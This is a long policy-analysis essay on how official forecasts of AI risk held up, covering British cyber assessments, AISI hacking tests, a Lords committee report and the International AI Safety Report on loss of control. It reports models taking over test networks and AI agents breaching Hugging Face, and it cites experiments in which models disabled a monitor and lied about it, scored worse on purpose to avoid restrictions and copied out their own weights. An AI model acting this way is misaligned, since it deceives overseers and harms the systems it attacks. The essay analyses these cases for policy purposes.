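| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
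| May | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a harder company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results show how hard it is to date a forecast by model releases. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, but a later version of the same model succeeded. AISI observed that a company can noticeably change what a model can do without releasing a new one.

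The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. The model started inside the network, nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It built Zero Energy partly to find out, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every run they completed. OpenAI rates both as a "Critical" cyber risk.

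Some of the caveats still apply. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public could not simply repeat the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". The staff who built the test were among the people best placed to judge the pace of progress, but they also underestimated it.

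The 2023 forecast, on the weaker reading, stayed true until about fourteen weeks after its end date. It is still true on the stronger reading, because nobody has shown that AI can replace human hackers against well-defended targets.

The government's 2023 forecast was good, and better than the word "unlikely" suggests. It gave a 25–35% chance to an event that happened three months after the deadline. AISI's staff recall that in the spring of 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and the government had made its forecast when models were weaker still. A forecast of 2% would also have been right about 2025, but it would have left readers much less prepared for 2026.

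### How Britain's cyber forecasts were renewed

British officials replaced their cyber forecasts before the old ones were badly out of date, but AI100's panels never did this with their sentence about an imminent threat. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect British organisations from cyberattacks, judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. In May 2025 it issued a new assessment running to 2027, again using the yardstick. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, presented the new assessment as declassified intelligence showing that attacks would become more frequent and more intense.

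The 2025 assessment updated the forecast about automated hacking. According to the compliance company ISMS.online, the NCSC considered a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" unlikely before 2027. This was clearer than the 2023 forecast because it specified an attack that was both complete and advanced. But officials had now called full automation unlikely twice, with a later date the second time. Someone who remembered only the word "unlikely" would have missed how much closer the danger had come between 2023 and 2025.

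The newer forecast expires in less than a month, and whether it holds may depend on what counts as "advanced". On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had been attacked with AI agents running on software designed for testing defences. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these agents exploited were new. An attack can be fully automatic without being advanced, so these cases don't clearly refute the forecast. Zero Energy suggests that the ability to carry out a more advanced attack arrived before 2027, at least in a simulation.

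Attacks on real organisations have lagged behind the test results. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. But in September, Martin (2026) found in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. Two months later the NCSC was reporting such a rise, so any official who had taken the lack of a rise over the summer as evidence that the warning was exaggerated would have had very little time to reconsider.

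NCSC's latest forecast, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (November 2026), looks ahead to 2028 and is more worried in tone. Britain will likely face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described a change in the "risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Within three years, official British advice went from expecting that full automation would probably not arrive in time to matter to asking everyone to prepare for something close to it.

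### Catastrophe within three years

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, concluded that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years" but that nobody could rule them out. The committee had set out to examine how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might develop over the following three years. It heard from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its adviser was Michael Wooldridge, who later chaired the 2026 AI100 panel.

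The committee defined "catastrophe", which most reassurances do not. It used the top category of the government's National Risk Register, which starts at more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. It treated existential risk separately, as a threat to human life worldwide.

The definition is useful, but the committee changed it before giving its forecast. Paragraph 130 covered deaths "and/or" financial damage above £10 billion, so financial damage alone could qualify. The forecast in paragraph 140 referred to both thousands of British deaths and tens of billions in damage. A cyberattack that cost Britain £15 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe under the first definition but not the second. The difference could decide whether the forecast comes true, because the committee's three examples of catastrophe included destructive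 hacking tools and the failure of critical infrastructure, either of which might do far more financial than physical harm.

The third example was the release of a biological or chemical weapon. The committee cited evidence that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. It thought an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.

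The committee had less evidence for "not likely" than the size of its inquiry suggests. It first wrote that most of its evidence suggested catastrophes were "less likely" within three years, which could mean only that they were less likely than the everyday crimes it had just discussed. Nine paragraphs later, it wrote "not likely" instead. To support "less likely", it cited oral evidence and five written submissions, from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government's technology department, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The last three sell AI, and the committee had warned that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or playing down the risks.

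"Not likely" is also not a term on the official yardstick. If the committee meant "unlikely", it put the chance of a catastrophe within three years at 25–35%. At the same yearly rate, the chance within ten years would be 62–76%, which no member of the committee seems to have believed. If it meant about 2%, the chance within ten years would be about 7%. Both are reasonable readings of "not likely", and a government would prepare very differently for each.

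The committee's forecast of smaller dangers has aged well. It expected language models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper rather than introduce new kinds of attack. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told members that the models lowered barriers to entry but did not yet offer transformative advances. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, was still making a similar point. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him as saying the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could find and use old weaknesses on an enormous scale. Familiar attacks can still do more damage than before if there are enough of them. The committee noted that even moderate improvements could do serious damage to badly prepared targets, as WannaCry had shown in 2017 by disrupting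 almost a third of England's NHS trusts.

### No warning indicators

The committee's most important finding was that nobody had agreed on which signs would show that a catastrophe was getting closer. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told members that experts understood the warning signs of a pandemic well but had not spelled out the equivalent signs for the more catastrophic AI risks. Part of the AI Safety Institute's job was to describe what might go wrong and how to measure it. OpenAI said scientific measurement of the risks from the most advanced systems was still "nascent".

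Other witnesses explained why this was a problem. John McDermid, who studies safety-critical systems at the University of York, said civil aviation engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly, but he did not believe the same analysis was possible yet for language models. Stuart Russell pointed out that the nuclear industry must show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, which AI developers could not do. He thought companies were trying to make AI systems safe after building them, when they should have been building safe systems from the start.

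The committee called the lack of indicators an "intelligence blind spot" but also wrote that there was "no cause for panic". Both can be true, since a danger can be distant even when people have no warning signs for it. But the three-year forecast relied on evidence from 2023, and without indicators the committee had no way to know when the forecast had stopped being sound. If a new model made a catastrophe much more likely in 2025, ministers would have had no agreed way to measure the change and know to stop relying on the forecast.

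The committee thought a catastrophe was not likely soon but, rightly, still wanted the government to prepare for one. It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the ways engineering progress might lead to a catastrophe, together with warning indicators. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies. This was much better advice than the AAAI panel gave in 2009 or the Stanford panel gave in 2016.

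AISI's hacking tests have since become something like a warning indicator for one of the three dangers. They are observable, they get harder over time, and they gave a clear signal in April 2026 and a stronger one in December. But they measure what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is. A minister would still need to decide in advance which result should trigger which response.

### Human extinction in words and numbers

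The committee was more confident about existential risk. It wrote that such risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within the next decade. It described the overall likelihood as "non-zero" and a "remote chance".

All three phrases appear on the official probability yardstick, but the committee's chapter on risk doesn't mention that scale. The only "yardstick" in the chapter is its table of deaths and costs. Members may have taken the phrases from government documents or used them as ordinary English. The table in this report shows what they would mean on the official scale.

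| The committee's phrase | Official range | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" not to happen within three years | About 95% to just under 100% | Up to about 5% |
| "Highly likely" not to happen within ten years | About 80–90% | About 10–20% |
| "Remote chance", with no period given | Above 0 to about 5% | Up to about 5%, whenever it might happen |

The first two rows fit together. If the chance is 5% in three years and the yearly chance stays the same, the chance within ten years is

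1 − 0.95^(10/3) ≈ 16%

which is in the middle of the range for "highly likely" not to happen. Someone could therefore read the committee as accepting roughly a one-in-six chance that AI would destroy humanity or something close to it by February 2034.

The third row contradicts this reading, because a chance of no more than 5% over any period can't be 16% within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, a chance of 5% or less over a decade would mean about 1.5% or less within three years, and the committee should then have called it "almost certain" that nothing would happen within ten years either. The members were most likely using ordinary English and meant "highly likely" as a minimum. But officials who work with the yardstick every day might well have read the words differently.

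None of the evidence the committee cited gives a probability for three years or ten. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute considered current abilities "meaningfully different" from those that an existential catastrophe would require. Both statements were about the systems that existed then, so they support a forecast for about the next year much better than one for the next decade.

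Russell was more specific, saying that language models were "a piece of the puzzle" but not on the direct path to superintelligence. They lacked, among other things, the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought a system would probably need to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that fixing this would take researchers more than 20 years. That statement gives little support to a confident ten-year forecast. Leading models now complete software tasks that take a person about a week, which is progress on the ability Russell named, though well short of a plan to overcome human resistance.

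The committee also reported that some surveys of people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. That would support its confidence, because a catastrophe that requires human-level AI can't be more likely than human-level AI itself. But Katja Grace's survey of 2,778 researchers, published a month before the committee's report, gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, within the committee's three-year window.

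### "Must not distract"

Drawing on its forecast of existential risk, the committee accepted that the government had a duty to "monitor all eventualities", but advised that this "must not distract it" from commercial opportunities and more immediate risks. It hoped that concerns about existential risk would decline as understanding grew. The executive summary calls these concerns "exaggerated", which is a stronger conclusion than the committee reached in its discussion. In the seven paragraphs on the subject, the committee described the danger as highly disputed and said there was no consensus on its long-term likelihood.

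The committee cited three sources for the claim that existential risk was a distraction: a lawyer at Clifford Chance, the company Kairoi and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI. They may have been right, since ministers have limited time and the government had just put much effort into the Bletchley summit. But the committee did not identify any urgent work that had stopped because of concern about extinction. Much of what it recommended for catastrophic risks, such as safety tests, warning indicators and systems that are safe by design, would also help against existential ones.

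The sizes of the two dangers also matter. A 35% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people amounts to 350 deaths on average, and a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to roughly 690,000 in Britain alone. These averages show that "highly likely not within the next decade" is a weak reason for giving a danger low priority. They aren't enough to decide how to spend money, because an official also needs to know whether spending would reduce the risk, and in 2024 nobody had good evidence about that.

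The Conservative government responded to the committee in May 2024, two months before it lost power. Tina Stowell, who chaired the committee, later welcomed the government's adoption of some suggestions about a register of AI risks, but that November she was still asking for improvement on warning indicators.

### The debate of November 2024

The Lords debated the committee's work on November 21, 2024, under a Labour government. The full debate is in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Stowell told the House that the committee's overall assessment looked sound and that the greatest danger was "failing to seize the opportunities". She also asked for better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failures, and said this mattered more as AI systems became able to act on their own.

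Paul Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, made the most direct objection. He said that the committee expected no existential catastrophe in the next three years, which was "not very reassuring" for people "who hope to live longer than three years". This is the main weakness of any short-term forecast, and it is especially serious for a danger that nobody could recover from. But Strasburger left out the committee's judgment that a catastrophe was also highly unlikely within ten years.

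Strasburger was also "not happy to rely on hope", a reference to the committee's wish that concerns would decline. He quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who had compared precautions against very unlikely disasters to fire insurance, and asked what the government was doing about the risk that people might lose control of AI and be wiped out. His argument doesn't require extinction to be likely, just as most people who insure their homes don't expect a fire. It depends on how much the insurance costs and whether it works.

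Other speakers drew different conclusions from the same forecast. Jim Knight, a Labour peer, agreed that an AI catastrophe was "not an imminent risk" but said that it needed "a regulatory response". This is perhaps the clearest example in this history of someone accepting a reassurance about timing without treating it as a reason to wait. Syed Kamall, a Conservative member of the committee, recalled that catastrophes were unlikely "in the next few years". By then more than nine months of the three-year forecast had passed, and Kamall left out its end date.

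Leslie Griffiths, another committee member, said he had disagreed with its approach from the start. He said he had objected when Wooldridge urged members to concentrate on the positive side of the subject. He described his meetings with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany was not building a bomb. Griffiths wanted Parliament to listen to people inside the field who understood its dangers, such as Geoffrey Hinton. His account shows that the calm tone was partly a choice, though not that the committee's forecast was wrong.

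Patrick Vallance, the science minister, answered Strasburger by quoting three famous researchers. Yann LeCun called fears that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton said it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a middle way. This described the disagreement accurately but made Hassabis sound less worried than he was. In 2023 he had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

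Vallance then said that a central team of policymakers and AI experts was monitoring AI risks. In the long term, he said, the team had to consider whether and when "autonomous harm" would emerge. He did not accept or reject the committee's forecast, and he gave no dates or probabilities of his own. That was reasonable for a minister who didn't know the answer, but Strasburger had asked what the government was doing to reduce the risk, and the work he described here would only monitor and study it.

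The minister's plans for legislation were more relevant. He promised a legal footing for the AI Safety Institute and binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models. The requirements were aimed at "systems that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", which addressed the main problem with relying on tests of current systems. However, he said the existing voluntary approach to safety testing was correct, although the committee had called relying on it naïve.

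### Two months before the window closes

As of early December 2026, the committee's three-year forecasts look likely to come true. AI has not caused an existential catastrophe, or any known disaster in Britain on the scale the committee described. This is almost no evidence of how good the extinction forecast was, since three years without extinction were very likely whether the true chance was 5% or 1%. Three years without a catastrophe are slight evidence against a chance as high as 35%, but can't show whether the risk was 2% or 10%.

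The evidence behind the forecasts has changed much more than the outcome. In 2024 the committee wrote that AI agents that could move around the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks did not yet exist. It cited the government's view that AI was "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, but did not mention that "unlikely" on the government's own scale means a 25–35% chance. Both statements were fair at the time. Since then, a model has taken over a hardened network in all twelve attempts, and criminals are using AI agents against real organisations, so a committee would need different reasons to reach the same conclusion today.

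The ten-year forecast runs until February 2034. If the risk of extinction was 5% over three years and the yearly risk has not changed since, the chance of extinction in the remaining seven years is about 11%.

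## The International AI Safety Report on loss of control

The Lords committee complained in February 2024 that experts had no agreed warning signs for an AI catastrophe. By then a much larger group was already reviewing what scientists knew about such risks. Governments had commissioned the review at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Three of the committee's witnesses took part, Angela McLean on the advisory panel and Stuart Russell and John McDermid as senior advisers.

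The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024 with 75 contributors. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated the advisory panel. Its members commented on drafts, but the writers decided what went in. The UK government, which hosted the secretariat, says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. The 2026 edition lists China among the countries on the panel, but not the United States, which had nominated a member in 2024.

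Unlike the White House in 2016 or the Lords committee, the International AI Safety Report gave no policy advice. Bengio explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post about the interim version, that the writers had been asked not to give any. Readers therefore have to judge from the evidence whether loss of control should affect current policy.

### The wording in three editions

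The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. Both define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

| Edition | Current systems | Coming years | Expert opinion on loss of control |
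|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | "Broad consensus" that they lack "the capabilities to pose this risk" | Unclear whether more capable systems will be easier or harder to control | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe enough to consider |
| January 2025 | The same "broad consensus" | Views on "the next several years" vary greatly | Implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood risk" that warrants attention |
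| February 2026 | They "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving | Likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous" | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention given the severity |

The International AI Safety Report's claim about current systems hardly changed in 21 months, but the wording around it did. In January 2025, the report changed the risk from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" and added a rough time window. A year later, it dropped the time window and no longer mentioned a separate group of experts who thought loss of control likely. It also dropped the words "broad consensus", so it now presented the claim about current systems as fact rather than as something experts agreed on.

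These changes may only be editing, but a minister comparing the editions can't tell whether the experts changed their minds or the writers shortened a sentence. Each section of the 2026 edition has a passage on what is new since the previous edition, which is more than AI100's panels provided. In the section on loss of control, that passage lists new evidence about what models can do but doesn't explain how opinion about the risk has changed.

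### Consensus about the present, disagreement about the future

The 2016 Stanford panel made a claim about existing machines and then a forecast for the "near future". The 2025 International AI Safety Report claimed agreement only about existing systems. It reported that experts disagreed about the future, and it included the views of the most and least worried. Quoting the report as evidence that experts expect no danger soon means leaving out the next sentence, which describes that disagreement.

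The International AI Safety Report also treated the sceptics' arguments fairly. Its 2024 edition described mathematical results suggesting that many goal-directed AI agents would gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. It then pointed out that most of this work assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can influence which goals a system acquires. It added that an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses that nobody can recall have spread for decades without bringing down the internet.

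This method leaves unclear whether "some experts" means three people or half the field. The International AI Safety Report did not state how many experts held each view, or what probability counts as "likely". The reason it gave in 2024 was that nobody had an agreed method for estimating the chance of losing control. But Katja Grace's surveys had at least produced a median estimate for extremely bad outcomes. The 2026 edition includes professional forecasts of AI capabilities and four scenarios for progress to 2030, but no probability for loss of control.

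So the format avoids false reassurance partly by giving readers very little that they can use for planning. Readers who think the danger is fanciful and those who think it is likely can both find their opinion in the text and carry on as before.

### What "lack the capabilities" rests on

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would need a system with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The claim about current systems concerns only the abilities, which include hiding behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut the system down.

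The International AI Safety Report had more evidence for hiding than for any other ability. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and later made false statements about it. Other models scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. These were laboratory experiments, some designed to provoke such behaviour, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

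The evidence on shutdown was more comforting, because models could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to spread on their own, such as passing the identity checks for renting computing power. In one experiment, however, a model did copy what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server.

The clearest obstacle to loss of control was AI agents' difficulty with long plans. The International AI Safety Report, whose evidence ended before December 2025, found that agents lost track of their progress and reliably failed on longer tasks, but also that the length of task they could handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled between December 2025 and November 2026. METR's figures, which are only loosely comparable, show it rising about eightfold from January to November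 2026, to roughly a working week. Doing a week of software work on someone else's instructions is still far from evading capture for months, but the gap is much smaller than it was when the report described it.

The 2026 edition also gives a reason to doubt its own claim. It warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected because models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests. If tests are becoming less reliable, so is any statement about what current systems can't do. This is a bigger problem for deception than for long-term planning. Developers were trying hard to build an agent that could work unsupervised for a month, and customers would have paid well for one, so such an ability is unlikely to have existed in 2025 without anyone noticing.

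The interim report named four abilities that would disproportionately raise the risk of losing control and were "currently limited": exploiting software flaws, persuasion, automating AI research, and replicating and adapting without help. Two of the four have since grown a great deal, as AISI's hacking tests and METR's study of Anthropic showed in late 2026. The four would make useful warning signs, but the report did not specify how much of each ability would be too much.

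### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report calls the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful and are hard to remove, but if it waits for proof, it may have no time left to prepare.

The International AI Safety Report gives the example of cheating at school and university, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of chatbots becoming available. A school that waited for evidence of AI cheating before changing its exams would have got that evidence at about the same time as the cheating became a problem.

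A little arithmetic shows why experts' disagreement about the probability need not settle the matter. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent half the damage from a disaster that costs $1 trillion. It pays for itself, on average, if the chance of the disaster is above

1 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2%

Experts should buy that safeguard whether they consider loss of control likely or only a modest risk. But the case for waiting depends on how much of the damage the safeguard would prevent. If it would prevent only 1%, the chance of disaster has to be above 10% before the safeguard is worth the money. In 2024 and 2025 nobody knew which safeguards would work on systems that did not exist yet, so even people who took the danger seriously could reasonably have doubts about acting early.

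The International AI Safety Report also considered lead time. In 2024 it left open whether the technical problems would take "many years of preparatory work". By 2026 it said that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation". This point is the most important part of the report for an official who is inclined to wait, and the Lords committee's three-year forecast had no equivalent.

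The International AI Safety Report identified two partial solutions, which were rules that take effect when particular evidence appears and requirements that developers show a model is safe before they release it. Both reduce the downside of acting too early, because a government can agree on the response now and carry out most of it later. Rules triggered by evidence still need tests that a model can't recognize as tests.

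### Updates between editions

The 2025 edition was out of date before it was published in January. Work on it had ended on December 5, 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a model called o3 before the report came out. Bengio added a note at the front. The model had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought was beyond AI's abilities. He told readers that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written, and that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out immediate new dangers.

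Bengio's note is the best update to an official assessment in this history so far. In it, he named the new evidence, admitted that it had surprised him, and told readers which parts of the document to trust less.

Later that year the report's writers began publishing shorter updates. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by the report's leaders in Transformer, explained that one report a year could not keep up. When the first edition came out, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were new and their implications uncertain. Nine months later millions of people used them every day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on October 15. It covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed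 in November and covered how companies, governments and researchers were managing the risks.

The project issued the updates because the field had changed, without waiting for a particular event. An annual report with occasional updates is better than one published every five years, but it can still miss an important change for months. The project does not appear to have revised its wording on loss of control since February 2026, although the events of that summer gave it good reason to.

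### How ministers and the press used it

The ministers who introduced the reports did not use the sentence about current systems as reassurance. When the interim report came out, the UK government accurately described it as exploring "differing opinions on the likelihood of extreme risks", including loss of control. In a foreword, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, listed "the possibility of autonomous systems exceeding human control" among the challenges that called for a global conversation.

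Later forewords were vaguer. In 2025 the British and French technology ministers, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, wrote that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading, and that "safety brings trust". In 2026 Britain's Kanishka Narayan wrote about trust, adoption and growth, and India's Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote about weak risk management and access to computing power. None of the four misused the report's reassurance, but they left out the warning that came with it and did not mention loss of control at all. Because the report was prepared for the summits in Seoul, Paris and India, they were the politicians best placed to pass on its more worrying findings.

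Press coverage differed in tone. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German technology publisher heise, called existing safety practices insufficient in its headline and said that the risk of loss of control "still exists". *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), from the small website Intelligibberish, was calmer, reporting that loss of control was being treated as "a longer-term risk" and not an immediate one.

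The writers had said only that current systems could not cause a loss of control and that the timing was uncertain, which allows for a short wait as well as a long one. Intelligibberish turned this claim about today's systems into a forecast, which the careful wording was meant to prevent. It is a single obscure example, and even there the heading was "Still Theoretical, But Getting Less So". The press handled the Stanford panel's sentence much worse in 2016.

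### Too alarming or too cautious?

The International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition covers eight risks and gives loss of control the longest section, about eight pages, though current systems can't yet cause it. Some experts whose work it cites believe that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. To them, the section's length may suggest more danger than the evidence does. The report explains that its focus is deliberately on risks where the science is least developed, because officials most need help there.

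The opposite complaint, that the wording is too mild, grew stronger in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) describes agents that were given a seemingly harmless task, set themselves dangerous goals while carrying it out, organised themselves into hierarchies and tried to hide what they had done.

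The UN's scientific panel, a separate body of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, assessed the incident in September. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the three conditions that his other expert group had set out in February.

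Whether the incident disproves the February claim depends on how loss of control is defined. The International AI Safety Report limits the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't qualify, and the claim that current systems can't cause a loss of control remains true. The UN panel defined it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The agents came much closer to meeting that definition, and arguably met it for as long as the breach lasted. An official who had read only the February summary could have been badly surprised by the incident, even though it did not contradict the summary.

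The UN panel phrased its uncertainty better. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also said that the uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. If the International AI Safety Report had put a similar sentence next to "current systems lack the capabilities", Intelligibberish's reading would have been much harder to support.

By then, Bengio's own statements were far blunter than the report he chaired. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), published on September 9, he called the summer's incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). On September 23 he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", as he recounts in *Professor Yoshua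 Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

Part of the difference is new evidence, since the July breach came five months after the report. Another part is that the report is a summary of the research, with a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views. Because Bengio leads both bodies, the UN panel's greater alarm isn't fully independent support for his own.

### A change of tone in Beijing

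A Chinese official text from outside both processes went further. Qiushi is the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, and officials read it as a guide to the leadership's thinking. On November 16, 2026, it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), in which 青原 (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, 青原 added, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and even threaten human survival.

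Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the post "Trump on superintelligence". The AAAI panel had been sceptical in 2009 that an intelligence explosion would ever happen, but the journal of China's ruling party was now discussing one as a practical problem for diplomats.

The passage is a single sentence in a long essay, and 青原 offered no evidence for the signs of escape. The sentence ends a paragraph on faked recordings of politicians, AI attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries, and about unnamed states that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs outside the UN. The essay argues for governance through the UN and for China's new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai,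 and a danger that no country can handle alone supports that case. Beijing had diplomatic reasons to issue the warning, though that doesn't make it insincere.

The timing supports the same conclusion. The essay appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. After the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" for AI. On November 27, a week after that announcement, Qiushi's website ran an extract titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026). The extract kept the sentence about human survival word for word.

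The warning has no end date or probability, so it will be as hard to disprove as the Stanford panel's reassurance. Its only reference to time is "already", which describes the models rather than the threat to survival. Nine months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had described similar behaviour as rudimentary and mostly confined to laboratories, and had concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

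## AI companies' statements that current models are low-risk

The companies that build the most capable AI models make narrower statements than expert panels do. The International AI Safety Report covered "current systems" in general, but a company releasing a model usually concludes only that this model, with the company's safeguards in place, poses a low risk of a particular kind of catastrophe. Like any claim about current systems, this conclusion does not cover the more capable models that the company builds later.

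Even if every such claim is sound, the small risks add up from one model to the next. Suppose that each new model has a 0.5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and that the leading companies build twenty of them. The companies could truthfully call every model low-risk, yet the chance that at least one contributes to a catastrophe would be

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%

The total risk would be lower if the models shared flaws, because their risks would overlap. Either way, no company's statement about its own latest model covers the total.

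A few assessments also cover models expected soon after the current one. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 that considered whether that model or others in the near future might cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its conclusion to apply to later models within a stated scope. A conclusion of this kind is more useful to an official than one about a single model, as long as somebody notices when a new model falls outside the scope.

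The companies tie these claims to written safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each, and list the safeguards a company should have before it releases a model that crosses the threshold. "Low risk" can mean that a model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but the safeguards should prevent harm. A claim that rests on safeguards can prove wrong even if no new model is released, because someone may find a flaw in them.

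### OpenAI's ratings, from GPT-4 to "Critical"

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and known dangers. The card contained no risk ratings. OpenAI found that GPT-4 could draft deceptive emails and explain some software flaws, but was worse than existing tools at discovering new ones. It also concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone acquire a weapon, though the model could make information easier to find. Readers could learn little from the first part of that conclusion about how much GPT-4 helped, because a source of information can be very useful without being enough on its own.

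In December 2023 OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, which rates risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI's ratings for biological and cyber risk later changed.

| Date | Model | Rating | Evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low for both | Solved 19% of hacking puzzles at high-school level and almost none of the harder ones |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Medium for biology | Could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat |
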